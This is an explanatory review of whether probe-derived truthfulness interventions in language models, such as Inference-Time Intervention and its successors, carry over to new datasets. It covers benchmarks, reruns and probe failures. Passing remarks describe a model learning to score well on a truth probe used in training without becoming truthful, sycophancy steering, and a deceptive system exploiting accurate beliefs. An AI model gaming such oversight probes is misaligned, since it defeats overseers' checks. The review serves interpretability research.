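# Whether probe-based interventions on language model internals generalise across datasets

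## Probes, interventions and the two ways of testing them on new data

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true. An intervention changes that internal state while the model runs, usually along a direction that a probe has found, in order to change the output. Researchers have built many interventions to make models more truthful, and they usually report gains on the dataset used to find the direction. Those gains may not carry over to other data, because a direction can separate true from false statements in one dataset for reasons peculiar to that dataset. An intervention along such a direction would have little to do with truth.

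### Activations, probes and directions

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, parallel units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head produces a small vector before the layer adds it to the stream. "Activation" is the general word for any of these vectors at a given layer and token. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, has 8,192 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

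To train a truth probe, a researcher runs statements with known labels through the model and records the activation at one chosen token and layer for each. To find where to read, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the activation at one token and layer from a true statement, pasted it into a run on a false one, and checked whether the model now leaned towards "TRUE". The swap had an effect at the tokens that name the subject, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Many probes read from the end of the statement, which is a sensible place for the model to summarise the whole sentence.

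The probe is usually linear. It computes p(h) = σ(θ·h + b), where h is the activation, θ is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

The fitted weights θ, which are perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, give one candidate for a truth direction. The other candidate is the difference of means, also known as mass-mean shift. It needs no fitting and equals the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, d = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

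A probe's weights can point in quite a different direction from the one along which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark explain that activations also vary for reasons unrelated to truth, such as topic, and the direction of that variation may overlap with the truth direction. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, adjusts the weights so that the unrelated variation disturbs the classification less. The resulting weights separate true statements from false ones well but match the truth direction less closely. With unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary within a class.

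The basic intervention replaces h with h + αd while the model runs, where α is the strength, and the later layers continue from the altered vector. The same formula works on the residual stream or on the output of a single head. Strengths are not comparable between papers because some methods, including *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), also multiply the shift by the standard deviation of the activations along the direction d.

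### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, x and y. False statements average (1, 2) and true ones (5, 4), so the difference of means is d = (4, 2). Within each class, x and y vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. Dividing each component of d by its variance gives the probe weights θ = (1, 2). The boundary runs through the midpoint of the two averages, (3, 3), so the probe's score is x + 2y − 9, and the probe classifies a statement as true when the score is positive.

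The false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" has activation (2, 1). Its score is 2 + 2 − 9 = −5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of truth below 1%. Adding d once (α = 1) changes the activation to (6, 3) and raises the score to +3, a probability of about 95%. The score crosses zero at α = 0.625.

Marks and Tegmark choose the strength α so that the shift raises the average false statement to the probe score of the average true one. Along d, α = 1 does this, raising the score from −4 to +4. Along θ, α has to be 1.6, which gives a shift of (1.6, 3.2). This moves the Chicago statement to (3.6, 4.2), where its score is again +3.

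So the probe gives both shifted activations the same score, although they lie in different parts of the plane. The model's output depends on its later layers, which played no part in fitting the probe. If those layers respond mostly to x, and switch the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" once x passes 5, only the shift along d flips the answer. If they respond to neither coordinate, no shift within the plane will change the output, however accurate the probe is.

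A flipped answer is not necessarily truer either. In the example, the intervention makes the model call a false statement true. Marks and Tegmark intended this because they were testing whether the direction had any causal influence. Researchers who intervene to improve answers also hope that pushing activations towards the "true" side at every token, as the model writes, will favour continuations the model represents as true. But the added vector is the same for every question and contains no facts, so it cannot supply Chicago's country to a model that never learned it. Pushing harder has limits too. At α = 4 the activation sits at (18, 9) with a score of +27, to which the probe assigns a near-certain probability of truth, but ordinary text never produces activations in that region, and the model's output may become incoherent there.

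### The question sets

Most tests of truthfulness interventions draw on the same few benchmarks.

- TruthfulQA: Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.
- Natural Questions: Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine and had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages.
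- TriviaQA: Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts, with documents that support the answers.
- MMLU: Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, compiled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, largely from practice exams and course material.
- SimpleQA: Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, assembled 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and grade every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

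SimpleQA also has a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which removes wrong labels and near-duplicates. The original had, for example, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating myths, SimpleQA tests whether it recalls obscure facts, and MMLU tests a mix of knowledge and reasoning. These differences matter for judging transfer because an intervention could make a model repeat fewer myths without changing its recall.

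In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question gets a perfect truthfulness score. They therefore score informativeness separately, since a gain in truthfulness alone may only mean that the model asserts less. The multiple-choice version avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to given true and false answers, but a shift in those probabilities does not show that the model would write anything different.

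Haas and colleagues describe TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated for modern models. Many intervention experiments use older or smaller open models, which have more room to improve, so a frontier model may not show the same gains.

### What stays fixed and what may change

The cleanest way to test generalisation is a frozen transfer test, in which a researcher chooses the intervention's direction, layers or heads, and strength on one dataset, then runs it on another without changing any of them or the model's weights. *Inference-Time Intervention* is a good example, in which Li and colleagues built an intervention on TruthfulQA and applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks. Freezing the strength is as important as freezing the direction, because anyone who tries ten strengths on the new data and reports the best has partly fitted the intervention to that data.

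A finetuning test, by contrast, trains some parameters further, and readers can easily lose track of which ones. The term covers three quite different procedures.

One approach is to learn the vector itself. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) freezes all of the model's pretrained weights and trains in two steps. It first gives each attention head a vector of scaling factors A, so that the head's output z becomes (1 + A) ⊙ z (each number in z gets its own multiplier), and trains these factors on a small labelled dataset. It keeps the heads whose factors grow largest, discards the scaling factors, and trains an offset vector v for each of those heads, which the model adds to the head's output from then on. This has the same form as ordinary steering, but v comes from gradient descent on the task, so it has to make the right answers more likely but need not separate true from false statements.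 The test of generalisation is to apply the finished offsets to data from outside the training set.

A carried-over direction test takes a direction found in one model and applies it unchanged to a version of that model with different weights. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compute a difference-of-means direction in a base model, which has been trained only on large amounts of text. They then use it to intervene in versions of the same model that were trained further, either on example responses alone or through the full process that produces a chat assistant. The dataset can change too, if the direction is computed from one set of statements and tested on another. When such a test fails, it may be hard to tell whether the new weights or the new data caused the failure, unless the researchers also test the direction on the new data in the original model.

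The remaining procedure, of which *preventative steering* is the main example, applies the direction during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests this method on two unwanted traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. The experimenters add a vector for the trait to the residual stream while they finetune the model on data that exhibits the trait. If the vector already supplies the trait, finetuning should change the weights less to produce it, and the model should show less of the trait once the vector is removed. They compare the result with the same finetuning without the vector, and with the original chat model under ordinary steering, where they subtract the vector as the model generates text. A probe can also be used during training by including its score in the loss or reward, but the model can then learn to score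 well on the probe without becoming more truthful.

| Test | Stays fixed | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen transfer | Direction, location, strength, model weights | The dataset |
| Learned offsets | The model's pretrained weights; after training, the offsets too | During training, the choice of heads and the values of the offsets; afterwards, the dataset |
| Carried-over direction | The direction | The model's weights, and sometimes the dataset |
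| Direction or probe used in training | Usually the direction or probe | The model's weights, which adapt to its presence |

### What a general truth representation would require

Successful transfer from one dataset to another is not enough to show that an intervention "captures truthfulness". The most useful standard for judging the results comes from philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

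Accuracy means that a probe of the representation correctly labels most claims as true or false when the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone cannot show that the probe detects truth, because usable test sets contain only settled, uncontroversial claims. In these sets, the true claims are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe for either of those properties would score just as well.

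Coherence means that the verdicts are consistent with one another. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should get opposite answers, a paraphrase should get the same answer as the original, and the method should extend to sentences joined with "and" or "or". Some early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Coherence can be tested without knowing the facts. For example, a coherent representation should reflect that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, even if nobody knows which. But what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so coherence, like accuracy, does not single out truth.

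Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. If a model stored truth along one axis but reversed the direction from topic to topic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as different decoding schemes. They concede that the criterion is partly pragmatic, since better tools might one day decode a representation that looks scattered now.

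Use means that the model draws on the representation to produce its output, as one would expect of a belief. Interventions are the natural way to test this. If shifting the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend a newspaper for a rainy walk, that is evidence of use. But nobody knows the overall algorithm a language model runs, so it is often unclear how its behaviour should change. A system that aims to deceive would also do better with more accurate beliefs, but this would not make its answers truer.

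These criteria concern whether a model represents truth, but "truthfulness in general" also requires the model to assert what it represents as true. Marks and Tegmark define truth as the factual correctness of a statement, and explicitly exclude correct question answering and deception. Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, however, score a model's answers. An intervention that captured truthfulness in general would therefore need a direction that meets all four criteria, and shifting activations along that direction would have to make answers truer in domains that were not used to build it.

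No single test covers accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A frozen transfer test of an intervention gives evidence about use and uniformity together, and about coherence only if the new data include negations or paraphrases. It gives little evidence about accuracy, because it measures the model's answers rather than how well the direction classifies the new data. Testing accuracy requires running the probe alone on the new data, which does not test use.

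Learned offsets are weaker evidence of use than they appear. They show that adding a vector at certain heads can improve answers, but training may have introduced something the model did not previously rely on. Tests on new domains can still show how uniform the improvement is. Carrying a direction over to a retrained model can provide evidence of use in that model, but it mainly tests whether the direction remains stable as the weights change. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately do not require this stability, since they hesitate to deny a model beliefs merely because further training has rearranged them. So if a direction stops working after finetuning, the original model may still have had a good truth representation. Steering during training is even less directly related to the four criteria. It shows what the weights learn when a vector is present, which is at most indirect evidence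 about use.

A probe's failure to transfer to a new dataset also needs careful interpretation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can contain both domain-general directions, which separate true from false across many kinds of data, and domain-specific directions, which do so in only one kind. They also argue that a probe trained on one dataset may pick up a mixture of the two. On that view, a failed transfer is evidence that the particular direction found does not generalise. To argue that no general direction exists, researchers would at least need to train a probe on many domains at once and see it fail as well.

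## A truthfulness intervention applied unchanged to three new datasets

The best-known test of applying an intervention unchanged to new datasets dates from 2023, when Li and colleagues built *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI) for LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters and no chat training. On TruthfulQA, probes on the model's activations told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because a probe that guesses is right half the time, while a model writing freely has no such baseline. Still, Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model has information about truth that it fails to use when it writes, and they designed ITI to close the gap.

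### Building the intervention

TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Splitting these up gives 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. The researchers run LLaMA-7B on every pair and record the output of each attention head at the last token. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers. The researchers fit one logistic probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads do no better than guessing, while the best, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, reaches 83.3% accuracy.

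Li and colleagues intervene only on the K heads with the most accurate probes. When they shifted every head instead, their best score on the benchmark was clearly lower.

While the model writes, the output z of each chosen head becomes

z + ασθ

where θ is that head's truth direction, scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength, the same for all heads. For θ the researchers normally use the difference of means. The addition happens again at every token the model generates. Because the push is the same for every question, the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector, which anyone can write permanently into the model's bias terms (constants that the layer adds anyway). ITI therefore amounts to a small fixed edit of the model.

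Li and colleagues chose K and α with a sweep on 81 questions, a tenth of the benchmark. The score rose and then fell as the intervention got stronger, and they settled on K = 48 and α = 15.

Fifteen standard deviations is a very large shift. If the activations for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means that the two averages are about 1.4σ apart, so a shift of 15σ is more than ten times that distance. The ratio is larger for heads with weaker probes. ITI therefore moves a typical "false" activation well past the "true" ones, far outside the range of the data used to fit the probes. This doesn't disrupt the model much because a single head contributes little to the whole. Li and colleagues found that even shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed the model's behaviour.

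### Results on TruthfulQA

For the main evaluation, Li and colleagues chose heads and directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Two finetuned GPT-3 models, the benchmark's standard graders, labelled each free-form answer as true or false and as informative or not. The overall score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. A separate multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which a true answer gets the highest probability among the listed candidates.

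The researchers compared four kinds of direction and tuned α separately for each. One came from contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues that looks for a direction without labels by requiring the probabilities assigned to two opposed statements to be consistent with each other. The researchers paired one true and one false answer to the same question as the opposed statements, and used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

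| Direction (LLaMA-7B) | Best α | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% |

In the random-direction control, a large push at these heads has little effect, so the gain depends on the direction of the push. The difference of means also beats the probe weights by a wide margin. This fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that the best direction for classifying is often a poor match for the one the model uses. Li and colleagues similarly concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causally influences the text.

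The gains were larger on two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had finetuned to follow instructions. With directions found separately in each model, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna. But on the original LLaMA-7B, when Li and colleagues limited every method to 5% of the questions, ITI scored 43.5%, while the much simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%. Using both scored 51.4%.

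These figures are not very stable. In the run for which the researchers printed the answers, 54.5% were true, against 45.1% in the table above. The reported standard deviation over five runs is 0.053, which must be a fraction (about 5 percentage points) because a single question out of 817 is already worth 0.12 points. This variation doesn't cast doubt on the existence of the effect, but small differences between ITI and competing methods on this benchmark deserve little weight.

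ITI changed what LLaMA-7B writes far more than how it ranks answers written by others. In the table, the share of true answers the model wrote rose by 13.5 points, while its multiple-choice score rose by only 3.1.

### How much of the gain is silence or evasion

The standard prompt for TruthfulQA makes it easy to score well by asserting less. It includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and an example where a question about the square root of a banana gets that reply. Li and colleagues saw more of these replies as they increased the intervention strength α. They describe choosing α as a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness that users should settle for themselves.

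At the chosen strength, uninformative replies account for only a little of ITI's gain in truthfulness. In the run with printed answers, the number of true answers rose by about 187 out of 817, while the number of informative answers fell by about 28, so the net rise in uninformative replies could account for roughly a seventh of the improvement.

The printed answers show a subtler problem in one category of TruthfulQA, where each question describes an obscure person who shares a first name with a celebrity and asks for the surname. LLaMA-7B normally names the celebrity, which is wrong. With ITI, the grader's verdict changed from false to true on eight of the 23 answers in this category, but none of the eight names the right person. Five are about the celebrity instead, such as one saying that Steve Jobs co-founded Apple when the correct answer was Steve Jurvetson. Two are refusals to answer,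 and one is just the word "Jennifer".

Other categories contain real corrections. When asked what happens if you place a mirror by your bed, the model originally predicted a ghost, but with ITI it wrote that mirrors reflect light and do not affect your sleep. Real corrections therefore account for only part of the gain, and the informativeness score does not cleanly separate them from the rest, because a true remark about the wrong Steve can pass as informative.

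The loss of informativeness was larger on a newer model. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) reran ITI on Llama 2-7B-Chat in *Steering When Necessary*. ITI raised the share of true answers from 66.8% to 94.5%, but the gain in truthfulness alone overstates the benefit, because the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 80.6%.

### The transfer test

Li and colleagues then applied the directions, heads and settings from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. They changed nothing for the new data, not even the prompts.

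Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply a correct answer but no wrong ones, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to write the "most plausible sounding but false" answer to each question. They gave LLaMA-7B the question without any supporting document and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. The model scored a point when it gave the true answer the higher probability, so guessing would get 50%. MMLU already has four options per question, so guessing would get 25%, and the researchers used a standard evaluation program for that dataset.

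| Dataset | Guessing | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 50% | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 | 14% |
| MMLU | 25% | 35.71% | 40.16% | 4.45 | 7% |

Luck in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for the 4.7-point gain on Natural Questions. The set had 3,610 queries, so the true answer scored highest on about 170 more questions. If the two runs had used independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, about a quarter of the gain. Both runs used the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. Even in the worst case, where ITI changed the outcome on nearly every question and most of the changes cancelled out, the gain would be 2.9 standard errors.

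ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from below chance, but only to roughly chance. The unmodified model scored 46.6%, about four standard errors below 50%, presumably because GPT-4 was good at writing tempting falsehoods. With ITI it scored 51.3%, which is only about 1.6 standard errors above 50%.

The evidence for TriviaQA is weaker because the test used only a small part of the benchmark. Oam Patel, the second author of the ITI paper, uploaded the file as *iti_trivia_qa_val* (2023), and a later group that reused it counted about 3,400 questions. With that many questions, the 1.5-point gain is about 50 answers, or roughly two standard errors if we again treat the runs as independent. This concern does not apply to the MMLU gain if the test covered a large share of that benchmark's 15,908 questions.

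Li and colleagues claimed only that ITI does not seem to hurt performance under the change of data and "may at least partially transfer", which is a fair reading of the results. It is harder to say whether what transfers has much to do with truth, because several other factors could have produced the same results.

### Other explanations for the gains

Li and colleagues did not report results for a random direction on the new datasets. On TruthfulQA a random direction changed almost nothing, which makes it less likely that any large intervention would have raised scores on the other datasets. Natural Questions may be an exception, because the model starts below 50% on a two-way choice there, so anything that makes its choices more random will raise its score, whether or not it has to do with truth. This cannot explain the gain on TriviaQA, where more random choices would have lowered the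 score from 89.6%. But it could explain some or all of the gain on Natural Questions, the largest in the table, and testing a random direction would have shown whether it does with little extra work.

The false answers are another reason for doubt. TruthfulQA consists of questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, so a direction fitted to it might encode something like "avoid the obvious answer", which on that benchmark is nearly the same as telling the truth. The new data have the same problem, because GPT-4 was instructed to make the false candidate sound as plausible as possible. A model that avoided plausible-sounding answers would do better on both without representing the facts any more accurately.

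There is some evidence that this explanation is incomplete. If ITI mainly worked by steering the model away from tempting false answers, it should have helped most where those answers were most tempting. ITI gained more points on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, but TriviaQA had little room to improve, and ITI removed a larger share of its errors. Repeating the comparison with unlikely or dull false answers would test the explanation. An intervention towards truth should still help there, while an intervention against the obvious answer should start to reduce accuracy.

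Li and colleagues suggested that the gain was stronger on MMLU because the format of its questions and answers resembles that of TruthfulQA. They may be right, but the resemblance is loose, and it is hard to see why exam questions should be closer than Natural Questions to TruthfulQA's questions about superstitions. All four datasets pair a question with an answer, so the test covers new subjects and new sources within one kind of text. It leaves open what the same directions would do to a summary, a conversation or a plain statement.

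TruthfulQA itself also has weaknesses. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The tree first rules out any option that implies another, because such an option cannot be the single correct answer. For example, if the options include both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", neither can be right. It then picks the remaining option that looks different from the others, which is usually correct. In the implemented version, a language model judged the options with the question hidden and got about two thirds right, compared with 22% for random guessing.

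This shortcut cannot have helped ITI. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's creators, explains that the odd-one-out trick works when a model sees all the options at once, whereas the original scoring takes each candidate separately and compares their probabilities. Li and colleagues used the original scoring, so LLaMA-7B never saw the options together.

ITI is vulnerable in a different way, because it learns from the labelled answers. *Judging by the Cover*, a project at the University of Utah, found that true answers in TruthfulQA are slightly longer and slightly more hedged than false ones, and that 25% of them open with a negation, compared with 6% of false answers. A probe can learn these surface cues as easily as it learns truth, and a difference of means will include them, so steering along that difference would make the model deny things.

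The printed answers look a bit like that. In the conspiracy theories category, ITI changed the grade of four answers from false to true, and all four new answers are denials. One denies that Salieri was a contemporary of Mozart, and the grader accepted it even though the two were contemporaries and knew each other.

It is less clear that a habit of denial could produce the transfer results, because answers in Natural Questions and TriviaQA are mostly names, dates and short phrases, and neither candidate is likely to begin with "No". A preference for longer or more careful wording could carry over if GPT-4's false answers differed in length or style from the human ones, but Li and colleagues did not report whether they did. Scoring the candidates without the question would help here too, because if ITI still favoured the true ones, it would be responding to their wording. The shortcuts are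 a good reason to distrust the size of the gains on TruthfulQA and a somewhat weaker reason to distrust the gains elsewhere.

Abstention cannot explain the transfer gains, because a model that only ranks two candidate answers has no way to decline. For the same reason, ranking scores would not show any harm from increased abstention. If the intervention makes a model more inclined to say "I have no comment", it will answer fewer questions from Natural Questions when it has to write the answers itself, including some it would have got right.

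The transfer test measured only how well the model ranks answers, which is a different ability from writing them. The model ranks correctly if it assigns a correct answer slightly more probability than one specific rival, even if both are very improbable. To write a correct answer, it must produce that answer from among everything it might say. On TruthfulQA, the intervention improved writing a lot but ranking only a little, so there is no reason to assume that the two change together on other data.

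Recent work with a related method supports the distinction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built vectors for hallucination in four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, froze the layer and strength, and tested them on TruthfulQA. The scores moved as intended in seven of eight conditions. When the models had to write freely, the effects of the frozen interventions carried over unevenly. (The data behind these vectors have a shortcut of their own, as the shorter of the two answers is the correct one about 65% of the time.)

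### Reruns and later versions

The 2023 result comes from one small model that is now very old, and later attempts to reproduce it disagree. Cheng and colleagues applied ITI vectors from TruthfulQA directly to Natural Questions and TriviaQA on Llama 2-7B-Chat, and measured the share of probability that falls on the true answers (MC2). ITI raised this share from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. But when Yin and colleagues reran the transfer test on the same model in 2024, ITI reduced accuracy on all three datasets. Whoever runs ITI must choose the strength, the number of heads and the way of scoring, among other things, and any of these choices might explain the difference. Since two competent reruns on the same model found opposite effects, ITI's gains on new datasets are not yet dependable.

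Even on TruthfulQA, ITI's success varies with the model. *REAL* (2025), which proposes a different way of choosing where to intervene, ran ITI as a baseline on a range of Llama and Qwen models. ITI improved the multiple-choice scores of several models and worsened those of others. In the worst case, the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first fell from 40.2% to 24.5%. There is little reason to expect ITI to generalise to new data in a model where it fails on the data used to build it.

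Most successors to ITI tried to make it stronger or more selective, and often moved away from the frozen test. Truth Forest, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, builds on a passing observation by Li and colleagues that a second probe, forced to be at right angles to the first, still does better than chance. Whatever separates true from false answers therefore occupies more than one dimension. Truth Forest fits several such probes per head and combines their directions. On LLaMA-7B it raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 30.6% to 77.2%, and the combined score from 29.6% to 63.2%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers suggests that informativeness fell from about 97% to about 82%. These results come from the benchmark the method was built for, so they don't show whether several directions generalise better than one.

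Cheng and colleagues instead intervened less often. A classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. When the classifier predicts that the answer is going wrong, the system deletes the last ten tokens and has the model write them again under steering, which is stronger when the classifier rates an error as more likely. They also tested six other multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, but they searched for suitable steering strengths on those tasks, so they did not apply the method unchanged. ITI, which they included for comparison, raised the average only slightly, from 65.1% without steering to 65.8%, and made no difference on MMLU.

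LITO is the most informative of the later versions about transfer, mainly because of the choice of what to refit. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces it, starts from the observation that different questions need different intervention strengths. On Natural Questions, Llama 2-7B-Chat answered some questions correctly only with a weak intervention and others only with a strong one, and it got some wrong at every strength. LITO therefore generates five answers, with the strength α ranging from 5 to 25, and passes the model's internal states for all five to a small trained network that judges which answers are correct. Of the answers judged correct, it returns the one in which the model is most confident. If there are none, it returns "I have no comment".

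For each dataset, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found new directions using data from that dataset. They used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with false answers written by GPT-4, and kept about 2,400 from each for testing. The directions therefore didn't have to transfer between datasets, and the comparison is useful because the models had to write their answers. If steering along a single direction were an effective way to get facts out of a model, the effect should be visible when the direction comes from the dataset being tested.

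Plain ITI mostly brought little improvement on the new datasets, even though Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reported whichever of the five strengths did best. Llama 2-7B-Chat's score rose from 29.2 to 31.7 on Natural Questions and from 70.0 to 70.7 on TriviaQA. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 1.2 and 0.1 points respectively. They used probe weights, which had been the weaker choice in 2023, so the difference of means might have done better. GPT-2, a much older and weaker family, sometimes gained far more. Its large version rose from 32.3 to 50.4 on TriviaQA.

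The score needs to be read with caution, though, because it is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, and a refusal to answer counts as truthful. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and the other 60 wrong scores 40. If it declines to answer 30 of those 60, its score rises to 53 without any more correct answers. Declining to answer questions it would get wrong is valuable, but it doesn't make the model's answers truer. LITO's improvements with Llama 2-7B-Chat, to 38.8 on Natural Questions and 74.0 on TriviaQA, come partly from such refusals.

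Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also trained LITO on each dataset and tested it on the others. Training on TriviaQA gave results close to those from training on the target dataset itself, which they attribute to the broad general knowledge its questions cover. Training on TruthfulQA transferred poorly. This is a problem for the 2023 test, and for the many later ones that copied its design, because TruthfulQA may be one of the worse datasets for finding a general direction.

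## Whether a truth probe trained on one dataset works on another

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found direct support for the suspicion that TruthfulQA is a bad dataset for finding a general truth direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, they trained probes on it with Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested them on eight other datasets of trivia, story endings and summaries. A logistic probe classified 82.3% of the TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54.4% of the answers elsewhere, where guessing gets 50%. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.7% for a probe based on the difference of means, the kind of direction that Li and colleagues preferred for ITI.

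An intervention gets its direction from a probe. If that direction can't tell true answers from false ones in new data, it is hard to see why pushing activations along it would make answers truer there. The eight datasets included Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where ITI seemed to transfer, so ITI's gains may have had little to do with truth. (An average over eight datasets could hide better results on those two, though.)

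Results from other transfer experiments conflict, partly because the probes classify different things. Some classify statements that a researcher wrote, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Others classify the model's own answers as right or wrong, which is harder because a model can distinguish true statements from false ones and still be unable to detect errors in its own answers. Most of these experiments report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores false examples above true ones.

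### Probes that share little across tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case against a common direction. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, on seven datasets: three of general knowledge (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of arithmetic word problems. Another language model graded the answers, and they fitted a logistic probe for each dataset on the activation at the end of the answer. The probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but their accuracy dropped a lot between most other pairs of datasets.

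The probe weights showed a similar pattern. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite), while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which were limited to a few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their chosen numbers.

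Probes trained on six of the datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of six separate probes, one per dataset, also did substantially worse, even though the researchers chose the weights using the seventh dataset. A more elaborate classifier, which routed each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a plain linear probe. Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

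On an unseen task, a probe trained on the other tasks accepted 52% of the right answers on average, but also 34% of the wrong ones. With the strictest calibration method tested, it accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones.

"Orthogonal" is a bit strong for these results. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a large overlap. A probe that accepts 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones also partly transfers to the new task, though not well enough to be useful.

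### What the word "not" does to a probe

A truth probe can fail when the test statements are negated, even though negation only adds one word to each statement and flips its label, leaving the facts the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements that place a city in a country, and tested it on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements without negation. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

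An early-layer probe would behave like this if it detected whether the city and the country belong together. When they do, an ordinary statement is true and a negated one is false.

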